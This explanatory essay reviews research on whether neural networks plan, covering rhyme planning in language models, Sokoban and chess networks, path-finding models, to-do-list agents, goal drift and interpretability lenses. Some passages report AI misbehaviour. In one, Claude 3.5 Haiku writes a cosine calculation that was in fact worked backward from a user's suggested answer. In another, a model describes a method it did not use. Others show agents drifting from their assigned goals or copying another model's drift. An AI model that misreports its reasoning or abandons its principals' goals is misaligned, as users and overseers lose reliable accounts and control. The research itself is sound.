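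Differences between the models probably explain much of the disagreement about the line break. The tools also differed, since the transcoder for Claude had 30 million features and Jacopin's had at most 2.5 million. But Jacopin's patching experiment didn't use a transcoder, and it still found almost nothing. Model size doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because Gemma-2-9B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. How Google trained or designed the Gemma models may matter.

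The choice of features also matters. Jacopin's features tended to make the model output a word at once. The "green" feature in Claude was active on the word "green" in many contexts, and seems to represent the word without causing the model to output it immediately. Such a representation is much better suited to holding a goal for later.

The disagreement between Hanna and Ameisen and Maar and colleagues is harder to explain by the choice of models, since both groups tested Qwen3. They used different measures of licensing. Let c′ be the steered line without its last word, c the original line without its last word, and g′ the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen compared

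P(g′ | first line, steering, c′) with P(g′ | first line, steering, c)

while Maar and colleagues compared

P(g′ | c′) with chance

The first comparison can miss real preparation because steering partly gives the model the answer, which leaves less for a helpful line to add. But the steered models found the new rhyme less than half the time, so a helpful line could still have improved the result considerably. The second comparison is more sensitive, but shared subject matter alone could produce a better-than-chance result. The most likely explanation is that both groups are right, and that the lines lean slightly towards their rhymes, often only in the last few words, but too weakly for the effect to show up when the model is already being steered.

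A similar difference in standards explains the disagreement about whether models plan the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model writes "an" correctly without steering, and they report that only the 14-billion-parameter model does so consistently. Maar and colleagues report planning in models with 1 billion parameters because steering shifts the balance between "a" and "an". The small Qwen3 models would probably fail by the first standard and pass by the second, since they have features for the noun but seldom use them to choose the article.

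### One set of models, one measure

Researchers would need to run all of these tests on the same models to settle the disagreement. A good set would include Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B, because existing results for them differ. Only Anthropic could run the tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

They would also need a common measure of licensing. One option is

L = log P(g′ | c′) − log P(g′ | c)

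where P comes from a separate language model that sees neither the first line nor any steering. Using the same separate model throughout would stop differences in the tested models' own word preferences from affecting the score. Suppose it gives "light" a probability of 20 per cent after "Soaring above bathed in a golden" and 2 per cent after "Soaring above where true joy will". Then L is log 10, or about 2.3. If a model improvises, L should average about zero, provided the intervention changes the rhyme and not the subject. Researchers could also delete more of the line, sample many endings, and see how far from the rhyme the advantage first appears.

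For each model, they would then change the rhyme at the last word of the first line and, separately, at the line break, and calculate L for the new lines.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Changing the last word changes the rhyme, but L stays near zero | The model looks up the rhyme when it needs one |
| L is clearly positive after a change to the last word, but a change to the line break has no effect | The model writes towards a rhyme that it works out from the first line as it goes |
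| L is clearly positive after a change to the line break alone | The model stores information about the ending before it starts the line, and writes towards it |

Researchers should swap the model's representation of one final word for that of a rhyming word, such as "night" for "sight", at the line break. This tests whether the model represented a specific word, and not only a rhyme sound, before it wrote the first word of the next line.

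## Does the network compare alternative courses of action?

On the search view, a model that writes towards a rhyme hasn't planned the line unless it also compared that ending with others.

Whether a network compares alternatives affects how it will behave when one of them gets better or worse. People often act on the first plan that comes to mind, but someone who has compared two routes to the station knows what to do if roadworks slow down the first. Most of the evidence comes from games, where the rules determine what each move leads to and a researcher can work out which other moves were worth considering.

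### A network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area.

The network that Guez and colleagues designed for such puzzles has a working memory made of grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The version that later researchers analysed has three layers with 32 channels each, and it runs through all three layers three times before every move. At each update, it calculates the new numbers for a square mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using small tables of weights called kernels. It keeps the channels from one move to the next, so it can continue to revise earlier results.

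The network was trained model-free. It gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off and 0.1 for every step. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99 per cent of new levels from the easiest set. A network with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84 per cent, and one with a built-in tree search solved 57 per cent.

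Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, looking for success in new situations, learning from little data, and gains from extra time. Chapman's block-copying circuit could handle new situations without search. Learning from little data is weak evidence of how the trained network picks a move, but gains from extra time are more relevant. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, report that letting the network process the opening position ten times before moving raised its solve rate by 4.7 per cent.

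The network also takes extra time without prompting. Taufeeque and colleagues show it walking in circles before it touches a box, mostly at the start of a level. It loses 0.1 points for every step, so training should have discouraged this unless the extra computation helped. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), the benefit of extra time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. It then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without it.

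### Watching a route form

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a model-free agent's network. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

Researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Probes that used only the 32 numbers a layer stored for that square did far better than probes that used the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store what will happen on a square in that square's own numbers.

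The readings from all the squares together form a map of arrows, which the researchers watched change during the first few moves of a level. Arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets until they joined. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box towards. These examples look like comparisons between alternatives, but the researchers picked them by hand, and a route that disappears may have been only a first guess that the network corrected.

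When Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds of computation, the arrows on the maps matched its later behaviour increasingly well. Among versions of the network saved during training, those with more accurate arrows solved more additional levels when given extra time. This fits the idea that the network uses the time to plan, although the accuracy of the arrows and the benefit from extra time could have improved with training for separate reasons.

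To test whether the arrows control the moves, the researchers built levels in which a box could reach a target by a short route or a long one. The network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's direction for "never" at squares along the short route and, at the box, its direction for the first push of the long route. In the last layer, these edits made the network take the long route in 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 per cent for directions from untrained probes. In the first layer, the edits worked only 56.2 per cent of the time. Similar edits to the player's path succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in every layer.

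This is strong evidence that the network acts on its arrows, but weaker evidence that it compares routes, because writing "never" along the short route closes it. A test of whether the network evaluates routes would leave both open and make one less attractive.

### How routes grow and die

Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe, because individual channels stand for directions. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, they classified 59 as "path channels" that store future moves. Wiping the memory of these channels before each move cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because wiping a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

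Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover later moves, up to about 50 ahead. The network can therefore store two plans for one square, such as pushing one box rightward across it now and another downward across it later.

Since the channels have clear meanings, the researchers could also interpret the weights that connect them. Suppose a box stands on square 3 of a corridor and the target is square 6. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets raise the "right" channel at square 3 and at square 5, where a push to the right would move the box onto the target. A forward kernel then passes activation from 3 to 4, because a box pushed right from 3 ends up on 4, and a backward kernel passes activation from 5 to 4. Once the two chains meet, the channel contains a complete route. These kernels are part of a transition model, since they encode where a push moves a box.

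Other kernels let a route turn a corner by passing activation to a channel for a different direction. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets put negative numbers into the path channels, which stops routes from growing through a wall or past a target.

The same negative numbers remove routes that reach a dead end. The kernels pass on both negative and positive activation, so a dead end weakens the squares that led to it, one after another. In one level, a chain growing back from the target went straight past a junction, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative activation then spread back along the chain until a different branch from the junction replaced the blocked one and connected with the box. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the second wall positive,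 the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall.

They tried the same edit on cases from 512 levels in which a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also have other functions.

One of those functions is to settle conflicts between directions. If a box could go down or right from the same square, the two short-term channels suppress each other there. In simplified form, with d and r for the activations of "down" and "right", each update gives

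d′ = f(sd − cr) and r′ = f(sr − cd)

Here, s is how strongly a channel reinforces itself, c is how strongly it suppresses the other, and f keeps the result within a limited range. Each update multiplies the gap d − r by s + c before f is applied, so if s + c is large enough, a small lead becomes a large one after a few updates. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one eliminated the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

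### A race between two routes

The network usually keeps the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last 2 squares. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When they instead left off the last 3 squares of the longer route and the last 2 of the shorter, the network kept the shorter one. The network therefore favours whichever route reaches the target first, or the one with the stronger activation if they arrive together. Shorter routes normally arrive first because a route grows by only about one square per update.

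A race may still involve evaluation. Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, is also a kind of race. It extends every route one step at a time and takes the first to reach the goal, without comparing the lengths of finished routes. The Sokoban network also has several candidates, and what happens further along each one helps to determine which survives.

The network is less clearly an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues say it is one, and they interpret the activations as a rough estimate of how good each push is. But the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step, which was part of the training reward. The preference for short routes comes only from the way routes grow.

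The weights are biased towards "down" over "right" when two routes are otherwise equal, and moving the player by one square sometimes changes which route the network chooses, for no apparent reason. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another, which matters a great deal in levels where one box can block the next.

### A knight sacrifice

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an external search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network has the same general design as a language model, but it takes in the 64 squares of the board instead of a sequence of tokens and chooses a move in one forward pass. It learned from the results of searches that used an earlier network, so it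 is a real example of the hard case that Guez and colleagues raised, a network trained to imitate a planner.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, although the knight never goes there.

Jenner and colleagues tested a chess network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected the solution, then copied the network's activations on the changed board into its run on the original board, one square at a time. Copying the layer 10 activations for the destination of the third move, counting the opponent's reply as the second, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. That is enough to reduce a probability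 of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Leaving aside the first move's destination and the square they had changed, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first's. Setting that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular type of piece, such as the knight. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do after the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they used for this test. The network therefore seems to represent some of the consequences of a future move.

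None of this requires search. The network may have learned that a certain arrangement of knight, rook and king calls for a knight sacrifice followed by a rook move, and it may represent both moves together as one familiar tactic. The rook move would then help cause the knight move even if the network considered no other line. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at single lines of play and didn't test whether the network compares several.

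### Two lines at once

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested this on 609 puzzles, each with two good lines of play, A and B. The network gave the first move of each line a probability of about one half. Disturbing the activations at the destination of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and the same happened with the lines swapped.

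Part of this effect is automatic. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so making B's first move less likely makes the others more likely. More importantly, B's first move depended on B's third. Each line seems to receive a score that partly reflects where it leads, and the network's output then favours the line with the higher score. This is a small search if the scores come from working out consequences, but not if they come from recognising two familiar tactics.

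Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. But another result counts against a simple store of tactics. The attention head that carries information backwards seems to treat the first three moves of a line, the third to fifth, and the fifth to seventh similarly, which suggests a more general mechanism. However, Cruz chose puzzles in which the network was already divided between two moves, so the results don't show how often it considers a second line when one move is clearly better.

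Even if the network finds the best line, it may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose at each layer if the later layers contributed nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output didn't. All three signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found were still present. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the last layers usually replaced with a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

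The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. These ratings come from separate runs on the resulting positions, so they weren't available when the network chose its move. They therefore don't show that the network evaluated two options and picked the worse one.

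The earlier layers may have been searching even on the puzzles where later layers overrode them, just as a chess player who works out a winning sacrifice and then loses her nerve has still searched. But these puzzles show that a search inside a network doesn't necessarily determine what the network does.

### Blocks and paths in language models

Researchers know much less about whether language models compare alternatives. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on Blocks World problems of up to six steps, counting picking up a block and putting it down as separate steps. The models had to fill in the missing colour at each step. At the first step, a linear probe predicted the colour for the sixth with an accuracy of 0.51, and it did better on nearer steps.

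With six colours, this is much better than a blind guess, but the prompt includes the goal. The last step of the best solution has to put a block where the goal requires it, so the goal alone rules out many answers. A probe given only the prompt would be a fairer baseline. Other probes could recover the current arrangement of the blocks, though less accurately after more steps. This shows that the models keep track of moves already made, which is easier than predicting the results of moves they might make.

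In another experiment, Men and colleagues hid the colours named in all the earlier steps and then revealed one of them. In one model, revealing the second step raised the probability of the correct answer at the sixth step by 0.24. They conclude that the models don't choose each step greedily, without regard to later ones. But a greedy model would also need information about which blocks have already been moved, so revealing a step would help it too. The researchers also looked only for steps in the best solution. To detect a comparison between alternatives, they would have had to look for a tempting mistake too, such as putting B on C immediately in the three-block problem.

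*Internal Planning in Language Models* does look for an alternative. It used small models trained to read a list of connections between numbered points and write a path from point 1 to point 2. Each problem had two correct paths, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and a decoy that didn't overlap with them. Before writing anything, the models had more information about the second intermediate point of a four-point path than about the first, as if they worked back from the goal.

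The researchers then took the problems that a model had solved and asked whether its activations before the first output also carried information about the correct path it hadn't written. They compressed the activations and the paths into short codes, and calculated

I(activations; unused correct path) / I(activations; decoy)

where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio was 7.60 for four-point paths and 1.45 for six-point paths. With training to predict several tokens at once, it was 6.29 and 1.82. The activations therefore carried more information about the unused solution than about the decoy, although the advantage was much smaller on longer paths.

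A model could produce these ratios without comparing the two solutions. If it worked back from the goal and marked every point on a complete path, it would mark both solutions and could then follow either. Both are equally good, so once the model had found them, evaluating them wouldn't help it choose. The researchers also didn't intervene on the unused path. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, "habit" replaced it, but suppressing a candidate removes it rather than changing how good it is.

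### Grading the four systems

| System | Does it have a transition model? | Does it represent several candidates? | Does an evaluation decide between them? | Does more computation help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Partly: its kernels encode where a push moves a box | Yes: rival routes for the same box | Yes, but by a race that ignores the cost of steps | Yes |
| Leela's network | Some evidence: it uses the consequences of a future move | Some evidence, in puzzles with two good lines | Some evidence, but the last layers can override the result | No suitable test |
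| Blocks World language models | Weak evidence: they track moves already made | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Path-finding language models | Not tested | Weak evidence: a correlation | Not tested | Not tested |

The evidence of search is strongest for the Sokoban network. The edit that made it plan through a wall is particularly convincing because it changed what the network represented as possible, and the plan changed to match.

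Leela's network always makes one pass of the same length, so the test of extra computation doesn't suit it. Cutting its later layers makes it play much worse, but this removes trained components as well as computation time. Leela's search program can solve the puzzles that the network gets wrong, but it runs outside the network.

### Changing the value of one candidate

To settle the disputed cases, researchers need to change how good one candidate course of action is while leaving it available. They should make the change at the end of that course of action, because editing its first move might just force the network to make that move.

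Researchers could test the Sokoban network on levels in which the route that connects first would trap another box. If the network simply picks whichever route connects first, it should take that one. If it evaluates the whole solution, it should choose the route that connects later, then switch to the first route when researchers remove the wall that causes the trap.

In chess, researchers could start with a position in which the network clearly prefers line A to line B. They could then take another board, where B's third move gives checkmate, and patch in its activations at that move's destination square. If the network switches to B's first move, the value of a line it had rejected affects its choice. Cruz suggests trying positions that don't occur in the training data, which would make familiar tactics a less likely explanation.

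To test whether a model compares routes, the path-finding task would need tolls. Suppose a model has learned to write the cheapest path, and the route through 11 costs 5 while the route through 17 costs 7. The expensive connection should come last on each route, so that the model can't choose well from the first connection alone. Before the model writes anything, the researcher finds the activations that represent the cost of the route through 17 and replaces them with activations that represent a cost of 3. If the model now goes through 17, it was comparing the routes. If it still goes through 11, either it made no comparison or it used a copy of the cost that the edit missed. As a control, the researcher should also try changing the represented cost from 7 to 9, which disturbs the activations in a similar way but leaves the route through 11 cheaper.

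## Does the plan persist, and is it held in the network or in its text?

People disagree about how long a state has to last before it counts as a plan. A network could compare two routes, choose the better one and lose the choice a few steps later. Hanna and Ameisen require only that the planned word come later than the next one, so a state that lasts for one line of verse qualifies. Bratman's example of a plan, a trip to San Francisco, requires a state that lasts much longer.

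People also disagree about what does the planning. It could be a single forward pass, a whole generation (all the passes that produce one response), or a model together with the notes it writes and rereads. This disagreement is linked to the one about persistence, because a plan that outlasts one pass has to be stored where later passes can use it.

### How long is long enough?

A plan only has to last until the agent carries it out or has a reason to drop it. A cook who decides to add the salt after the onions may need that plan for only five minutes. Similarly, a state that lasts for seven words can be a plan for a seven-word line.

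The meaning of "lasting" is less obvious in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "rabbit" features were active only at the line break. Later positions could still use them through attention, so the plan lasted as a stored record without staying active.

A better argument for requiring more time is that little can go wrong in seven words, so reaching "rabbit" doesn't show that the model would have kept to that ending if something had interfered.

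### One to-do list, three possible planners

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent writes a list: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, run the test again. It works through the list over the next hour, crossing off each item and adding a fifth when the test fails.

| Possible planner | What it does | Does it plan? |
|---|---|---|
| One forward pass during the second step | Uses the list and the work so far to produce one token of a command | Only if its activations represent something later that shapes this token |
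| The generation that wrote the list | Works out four steps and puts them in order | Yes, but it ended before the work began, so it couldn't keep to the plan |
| The model together with its list, over the hour | Follows the list, finds a way to do each step, and revises the list when the test fails | Yes, and it appears to meet most of Bratman's conditions |

It seems best to choose the smallest unit that contains both the plan and the behaviour the plan is meant to explain. For the last word of a couplet, that unit is one generation. For an hour of debugging, it is the model together with its written list. Someone who says the agent doesn't plan, because no single pass does, has chosen too small a unit. But a claim about a larger unit is less informative about the network, because a model that depends on its list may be unable to keep track of four steps without it.

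### A secret word that nobody wrote down

If a model makes a choice without writing it down, later passes can recover the choice only from the rest of the text or from the activations computed on that text. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this. In Hangman, one player thinks of a secret word and the other guesses letters. A model may choose a word in its private reasoning, but standard chat systems discard that reasoning after each reply.

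After four turns, the researchers split the game into several copies. In one copy they asked the model for its word. In each of the others they asked whether its word was one of five candidates, all of which fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the other four. Four open models each played 50 games and passed 2 to 12 per cent of them. When the researchers kept all the private reasoning, the same models passed 82 to 98 per cent of the time. A short private note that the model rewrote every turn worked about as well, with pass rates of 76 to 100 per cent.

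Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model can't succeed from the public conversation alone. Suppose "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the letters so far, and the next guess is "a". The right answer depends on which word the model chose, but the conversation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities for each reply are the same too, and it can't be right about both words.

This is a good argument about a word that the model picked by chance and then lost. It doesn't cover a model whose choice depends only on the opening message. A model that always picked "jazz" when invited to play could pick it again on every turn and never contradict itself. The low scores suggest that these models seldom do this, but they don't suggest that the models couldn't.

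### Agents that stray from their own lists

A model may not follow a plan it has written down. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then do the task one action at a time with the plan in view. The researchers counted a plan as kept if the model performed every step they could check, in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between. On three sets of tasks, the models kept 12 to 45 per cent of their plans, depending on the model and the task. On a fourth set, they kept 42 to 68 per cent.

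Agents were much worse at keeping long plans than short ones. In one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73 per cent of its shortest plans but only 10 per cent of those with eight to ten steps. An agent with a constant 80 per cent chance of performing each step as listed would keep only 0.8⁹, or about 13 per cent, of its nine-step plans, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that a plan loses its influence as the work goes on.

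Departing from a plan can also be sensible, as it was for the people who walked round the fence on their way to the Boston subway. But in these experiments agents did better when a separate program made them follow the type of plan they had chosen. Their success rate rose from 48 to 92 per cent on simulated household tasks, and from 36 to 44 per cent on software bugs. Some of the gain on household tasks may instead come from trying several plans and keeping the most promising attempt, which was part of the type of plan that worked best on those tasks.

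An agent's actions may match its list without the list having caused them, since a model with good debugging habits would write a sensible list and act sensibly anyway. The best way to check is to change the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,120 attempts by four models to fix software bugs, in which the researchers varied the plan they supplied. Without a plan, the agents followed routines from their training, which partly overlapped with the standard plan, and they fixed fewer bugs. A poor plan was worse than none. When the researchers repeated the standard plan every five steps, the agents departed from it less and fixed more bugs. A plan in the text can therefore influence an agent, and seems to do so more reliably when the agent has seen it recently.

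### Goal drift

An agent may revise its list many times while pursuing the same goal. Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its original goal "goal drift". In the first systematic test, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio. A system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, gave each model a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails from their colleagues making the case for profits, but none of these contained an instruction to change the goal.

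The main drift score is the share of the available budget that a model puts into suitable companies without this pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the goal was profit and the prompt stated it plainly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to pursue only that goal greatly reduced drift. With that instruction, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

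Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds of trading. However, the goal stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the models could consult it before every trade. The result shows that they kept using that text, but not that they held the goal anywhere else.

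In another experiment, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt. The newer models had GPT-4o-mini's transcript but not its activations, so they can only have picked up the drift from the text. In a related test, many models put new money into the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

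Menon and colleagues also had each model pursue profit for 15 rounds, then rewrote the original system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Copying is a better explanation than commitment for why the models carried on. Arike and colleagues had found evidence that models drift partly because they repeat patterns in a long context, and Qwen3-235B continued GPT-4o-mini's pattern as readily as its own. A committed agent keeps its goal when its surroundings push it elsewhere and gives the goal up when the reason for it has gone, but these models did the opposite in both experiments.

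### Blocking the way

Putting an obstacle in an agent's way can show whether it is holding to a plan or just continuing from its last few steps. Some experiments with language models come close to this test. Lindsey and colleagues redirected Claude 3.5 Haiku from "rabbit" to "habit", but they intervened at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. Hanna and Ameisen introduced an obstacle partway through by forcing the wrong article on their models, though only one word from the end. The best models sometimes still reached the intended noun.

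A longer test could use couplets that a model nearly always ends with "rabbit". The researcher lets the model write "His hunger was", forces the next word to be "a" instead of "like", and lets the model finish the line. In half of the runs, the researcher also replaces "rabbit" with "habit" in the activations at the line break. If the model still ends with "rabbit" without the replacement, perhaps by writing "a match for any rabbit", and does so much less often with it, the model was keeping to its planned ending. If both sets of runs end the same way, the model was only continuing from the latest words.

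The researcher could also forbid the word "rabbit" itself after "like a". If the model's plan has more than one level, the model should drop the word but keep the rhyme, and choose its remaining words to suit the new ending. If it continued with "starving" and then wrote any word that fit the grammar, that would count against its having such a plan.

For the agent with the to-do list, the obstacle could be a testing tool that stops working after the second step. As a control, a fresh agent gets the same files and the same broken tool, but no list. If the first agent looks for another way to run the test and the fresh one rarely does, the earlier plan is affecting the first agent's behavior. If both agents behave alike, or the first crosses off the step without running anything, that would count against commitment. A committed agent should also stop if the user says that the bug no longer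 matters.

This experiment could also show where the agent holds its plan. In one version, the researcher deletes the list and has the model recompute all its activations from the remaining text. In another, the researcher leaves the existing activations alone but prevents later positions from attending to the list. If the agent continues with its plan only in the second version, activations at other positions held the plan. If it continues in both, the rest of the text was enough to reconstruct the plan.

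### Working backwards from 4

A model's written reasoning can differ from its internal computation, even within a single response. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But inside the network, one set of features had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit.

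A second example is more relevant to planning. The model was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote out a solution in which the cosine was 0.8. Tracing showed that it got 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5, so the network worked backward from the user's answer, even though the written solution starts with the cosine.

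Lindsey and colleagues checked this by suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", which moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the answer the user suggested, and the model consistently produced a chain of reasoning that ended at the new one. In a comparison problem it could solve, which required the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

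The state that produces 0.8 is goal-directed, because the model writes 0.8 to get 4 when it multiplies by 5, and it would write a different number if the target were different. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's backward planning better than most couplets do, because anyone can check that 0.8 leads to 4, whereas "starving" only makes "rabbit" more likely. The model also needs something like a transition model, since it has to represent what the multiplication will do to the number it writes.

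The model took its goal from the user, but the user didn't supply 0.8, and people often plan for goals that others set. A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from one prompt, which the researchers chose because they already suspected what they would find. They also couldn't explain why the model used the suggested answer at all.

In this example, the planner is hard to locate in either the network or the text alone. The target came from the user's message. The 5 came partly from that message and partly from the model's own earlier words, "Multiplying this by 5". The model did the division in its activations, then wrote the result into the text as if it were a calculated cosine.

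### Steps that never reach the page

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied reasoning that a model doesn't write down at all. They borrow the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a small store of information that many parts of the brain can use at once. To look for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It works like the logit lens, but first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to the activations. Leaving out a normalising step, it calculates

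scores = U J h, where J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and position, h_final for those in the final layer at the same position or any later one, and U for the matrix from the logit lens. J is the average effect of a small change in h on h_final, over a thousand prompts. The lens therefore lists words that the activations would tend to make the model write, now or later.

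On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the model wrote only "8". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this type, swaps changed the answer to match 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" direction wasn't just encoding the answer "8". For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

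Removing the ten most active of these directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly changed it on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The written working seems to serve some of the same function as the internal states.

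This is strong evidence for reasoning in several unwritten steps, but most of it isn't evidence of planning. Working out that the animal is a spider is a step in an inference. The model doesn't choose it as an action that will lead to a goal.

The paper's example of planning is a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's representation, the ending became "morning light". "Morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does, so the represented ending affected the word before it. The reported change in this example covers only the last two words, although Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the whole line as changing.

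The researchers also made the exchange at every position, so it was still pushing the model towards "light" when the model chose "morning". The result therefore can't show that a choice made at the line break lasted until then. Making the exchange only at the line break would test this.

Another of their experiments shows that a network can hold an early state until it is relevant. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the direction for "lightning" throughout the user's message. In its reply, the model reported a thought about lightning, and it didn't write the word before that point. Because the researchers added the state themselves, the experiment shows what the network can do with such a state, but not that it forms one by itself.

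The lens also has trouble with plans in particular. It gives a set of words without the relations between them, so a set containing "test", "fix" and "run" doesn't show which comes first. It can miss ideas that need more than one token, and well-practised behaviour may not pass through the states it reads at all. A model may also still have a plan after the plan's words disappear from the lens. When a list of colours followed a list of animals, the animals soon disappeared from the lens, but attention could still retrieve the earlier activations.

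### Whose plan is in the notebook?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with a failing memory who looks up a museum's address in his notebook. They argue that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does for him what the brain does for other people. One could say the same of a model's to-do list. The Hangman results fit this view well, since a short private note restored almost everything the models had lost. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing tokens and reading them back may be one of the ways a model computes. If so, its reasoning can continue far beyond the depth of one pass, but the text can carry only a limited amount of information forward.

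One objection to counting a written plan as the model's own is that models also follow text they didn't write. Qwen3-235B took up GPT-4o-mini's bad habits from a transcript, as if Otto had picked up a stranger's notebook and started keeping the stranger's appointments. But Otto would also follow a forged entry in his own notebook, and the genuine entries would still be his. The low rate at which agents keep to their lists is a bigger problem. Otto's notebook is a good candidate for part of his memory because he relies on it without question, and it would be a much weaker candidate if he ignored most of what it said.

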